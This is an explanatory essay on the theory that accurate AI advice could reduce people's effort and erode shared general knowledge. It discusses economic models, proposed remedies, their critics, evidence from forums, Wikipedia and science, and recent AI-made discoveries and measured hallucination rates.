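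People who work on a problem learn about their own case and also gain general knowledge that others can use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and other programmers benefit if she explains the solution online. She gains almost nothing from helping them, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how much effort to make. General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear, so people have to keep adding to it.

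An AI system then arrives that gives good advice about particular cases. The better its advice, the less people gain by working things out for themselves. They make less effort, and as a side effect they add less to general knowledge. In a simplified notation, general knowledge changes from one generation to the next like this:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / (s + 1/(Xₜ + cₜ))

*X* is the stock of general knowledge, *c* is what people add to it, and *s* is how fast the world changes. What people add depends on their effort and on how many of them share what they learn. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and the stock is 5. If people add 5, the stock stays at 5. If they add only 2.5, it falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and would eventually settle at about 3.9. But the theory predicts that it would fall further, because people gain less from studying a particular case when they have less general knowledge to apply to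 it, so they make even less effort.

Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34%.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Lower when AI is more accurate, but above zero |
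| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High if it starts above a tipping point; otherwise zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, whatever the starting point |

The figure of 4 comes from the case where almost no general knowledge is left. Keeping a very small stock *X* from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, so with an elasticity of *ε*, people's effort is proportional to *X* to the power *ε*/2. If *ε* is more than 4, effort falls faster than *X*² as *X* shrinks, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

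The exact figure depends on the form of the economists' equations, and they did not measure the elasticity in any real profession. Economists usually find that working hours respond to pay much less than this. But asking a chatbot instead of working something out is an easier change than working fewer hours, so effort at learning could respond more than hours do.

### What would prevent a collapse

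In this theory, sharing knowledge more widely always helps, because each person's effort benefits more people. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the research centre that published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and internet search as examples. Compulsory training also helps because it sets a minimum level of effort, as it does for doctors, who must study for years. If AI systems produce some general knowledge themselves, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it still shrinks unless they produce a lot.

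A more controversial remedy is to make AI less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate advice can leave society better off, while very accurate advice can do more harm than good in the long run. The Stone Center describes a policy that would temporarily ban AI systems that give such personal advice, to let general knowledge recover, and then permanently limit their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company wants to make its product worse and that governments would struggle to check whether other countries were complying. A limit would also give some patients worse medical advice today to prevent a loss that may never happen.

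Critics also dispute the assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the theory is identical and that generations do not overlap, which leaves out older people who teach younger ones. If some people study a subject because they enjoy it, they might preserve enough knowledge for others to build on. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI could help people share more of what they learn, so that less effort would produce more public knowledge. For example, a doctor who never had time to write up an unusual case could do it in an hour with a language model.

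A related theory connects collapse with homogenisation. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares specialised AI systems, each trained on local data or a single topic, with one global system. In this theory, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes people worse at learning about at least one aspect of the world. For instance, a farming region might lose accurate advice about its soil, even if the global system were better on most other subjects.

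### Public forums, Wikipedia and science

The clearest sign that people are sharing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Experienced users also posted less, and good questions declined along with poor ones.

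Kallel and El Louadi caution that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats or company documents. If so, programmers are still solving new problems, but strangers can no longer find their solutions on a public page. The AI company might train its next model on those chats, and the knowledge would then survive in a form that only the company controls.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed both AI and social video. Fewer visitors could eventually mean fewer volunteers. But visits do not measure what people know, since someone can learn the same fact from a chatbot trained on Wikipedia.

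A stronger test would check whether AI systems give worse advice on topics where people have stopped contributing, such as recently released software. The theory implies that this should eventually happen, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

Scientists may also be concentrating on fewer subjects. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics across science and 22% less engagement between scientists. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it draws researchers towards established questions.

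Much of this research used older kinds of machine learning, not language models. Ambitious scientists may also have been quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the difference in output. A field can progress faster when many people work on its most promising problem, so a narrower range of topics is not always harmful. The danger is that nobody studies a subject that later turns out to matter, such as an obscure family of viruses.

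### Accepting answers without reasons

A society could keep all its facts and still lose track of why it believes them. Hila describes knowledge as something a whole community justifies together. Commuters cross a bridge because they trust its engineers, and the engineers rely on equations that mathematicians have proved. None of them could justify everything they depend on, but at each step somebody understands the reasons. In Hila's account, people therefore have a duty to understand the reasons in their own field and to judge whether their sources in other fields are reliable.

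If engineers stopped asking a language model for reasons, as Hila fears, they might still build sound bridges for years. But when a new material or a changing climate made the old standards unsafe, they would struggle to revise them, because revising a standard requires knowing what it was for.

The obvious reply is that people have always accepted answers without reasons. Schoolchildren believe their textbooks, and few encyclopedia readers check the sources. Hila accepts that most of what anyone knows comes from institutions they trust. So a chatbot as reliable as a good encyclopedia would seem no worse for society.

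This reply works well for commuters but less well for engineers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge instead of looking it up has only changed sources, and the experts behind the answer still understand it. If the experts stop understanding it too, everyone is trusting an answer that nobody understands. Experts can still safely delegate a good deal. Engineers have used software to calculate loads for decades without doing the arithmetic, and this is safe because other people test the software and know how it works.

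Models can also give reasons when asked, and someone who reads and checks an explanation may understand more than before. The argument therefore depends on whether professionals ask for explanations and check them. Researchers could ask engineers or doctors to defend recent decisions without AI, both before and after their employer adopts it, and see whether their explanations get worse.

### New knowledge from AI

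The basic version of the collapse theory assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, a report by OpenAI, says that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Publishing the proof also partly answers Hila, because the reasons for the result are public even if few people can follow them.

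In a less clear example from biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations. Still, the dispute shows that it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has discovered something new or repeated what people had already found.

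Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a proof needs no new observations and a computer can check it. Much other general knowledge begins when someone notices something unexpected, as when a doctor sees three patients with the same strange rash. An AI system can find such patterns only if people or instruments record them. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against a collapse in mathematics, but weaker evidence about medicine and other fields where people learn from practice.

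It also matters whether AI systems admit what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

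These rates come from one test, and a model that rarely guesses may also answer fewer questions correctly. But they suggest that how often a model guesses depends on how companies build it. A model can give the same wrong guess to everyone who asks the same question. People who learn that the model has no answer have a reason to look for one elsewhere.
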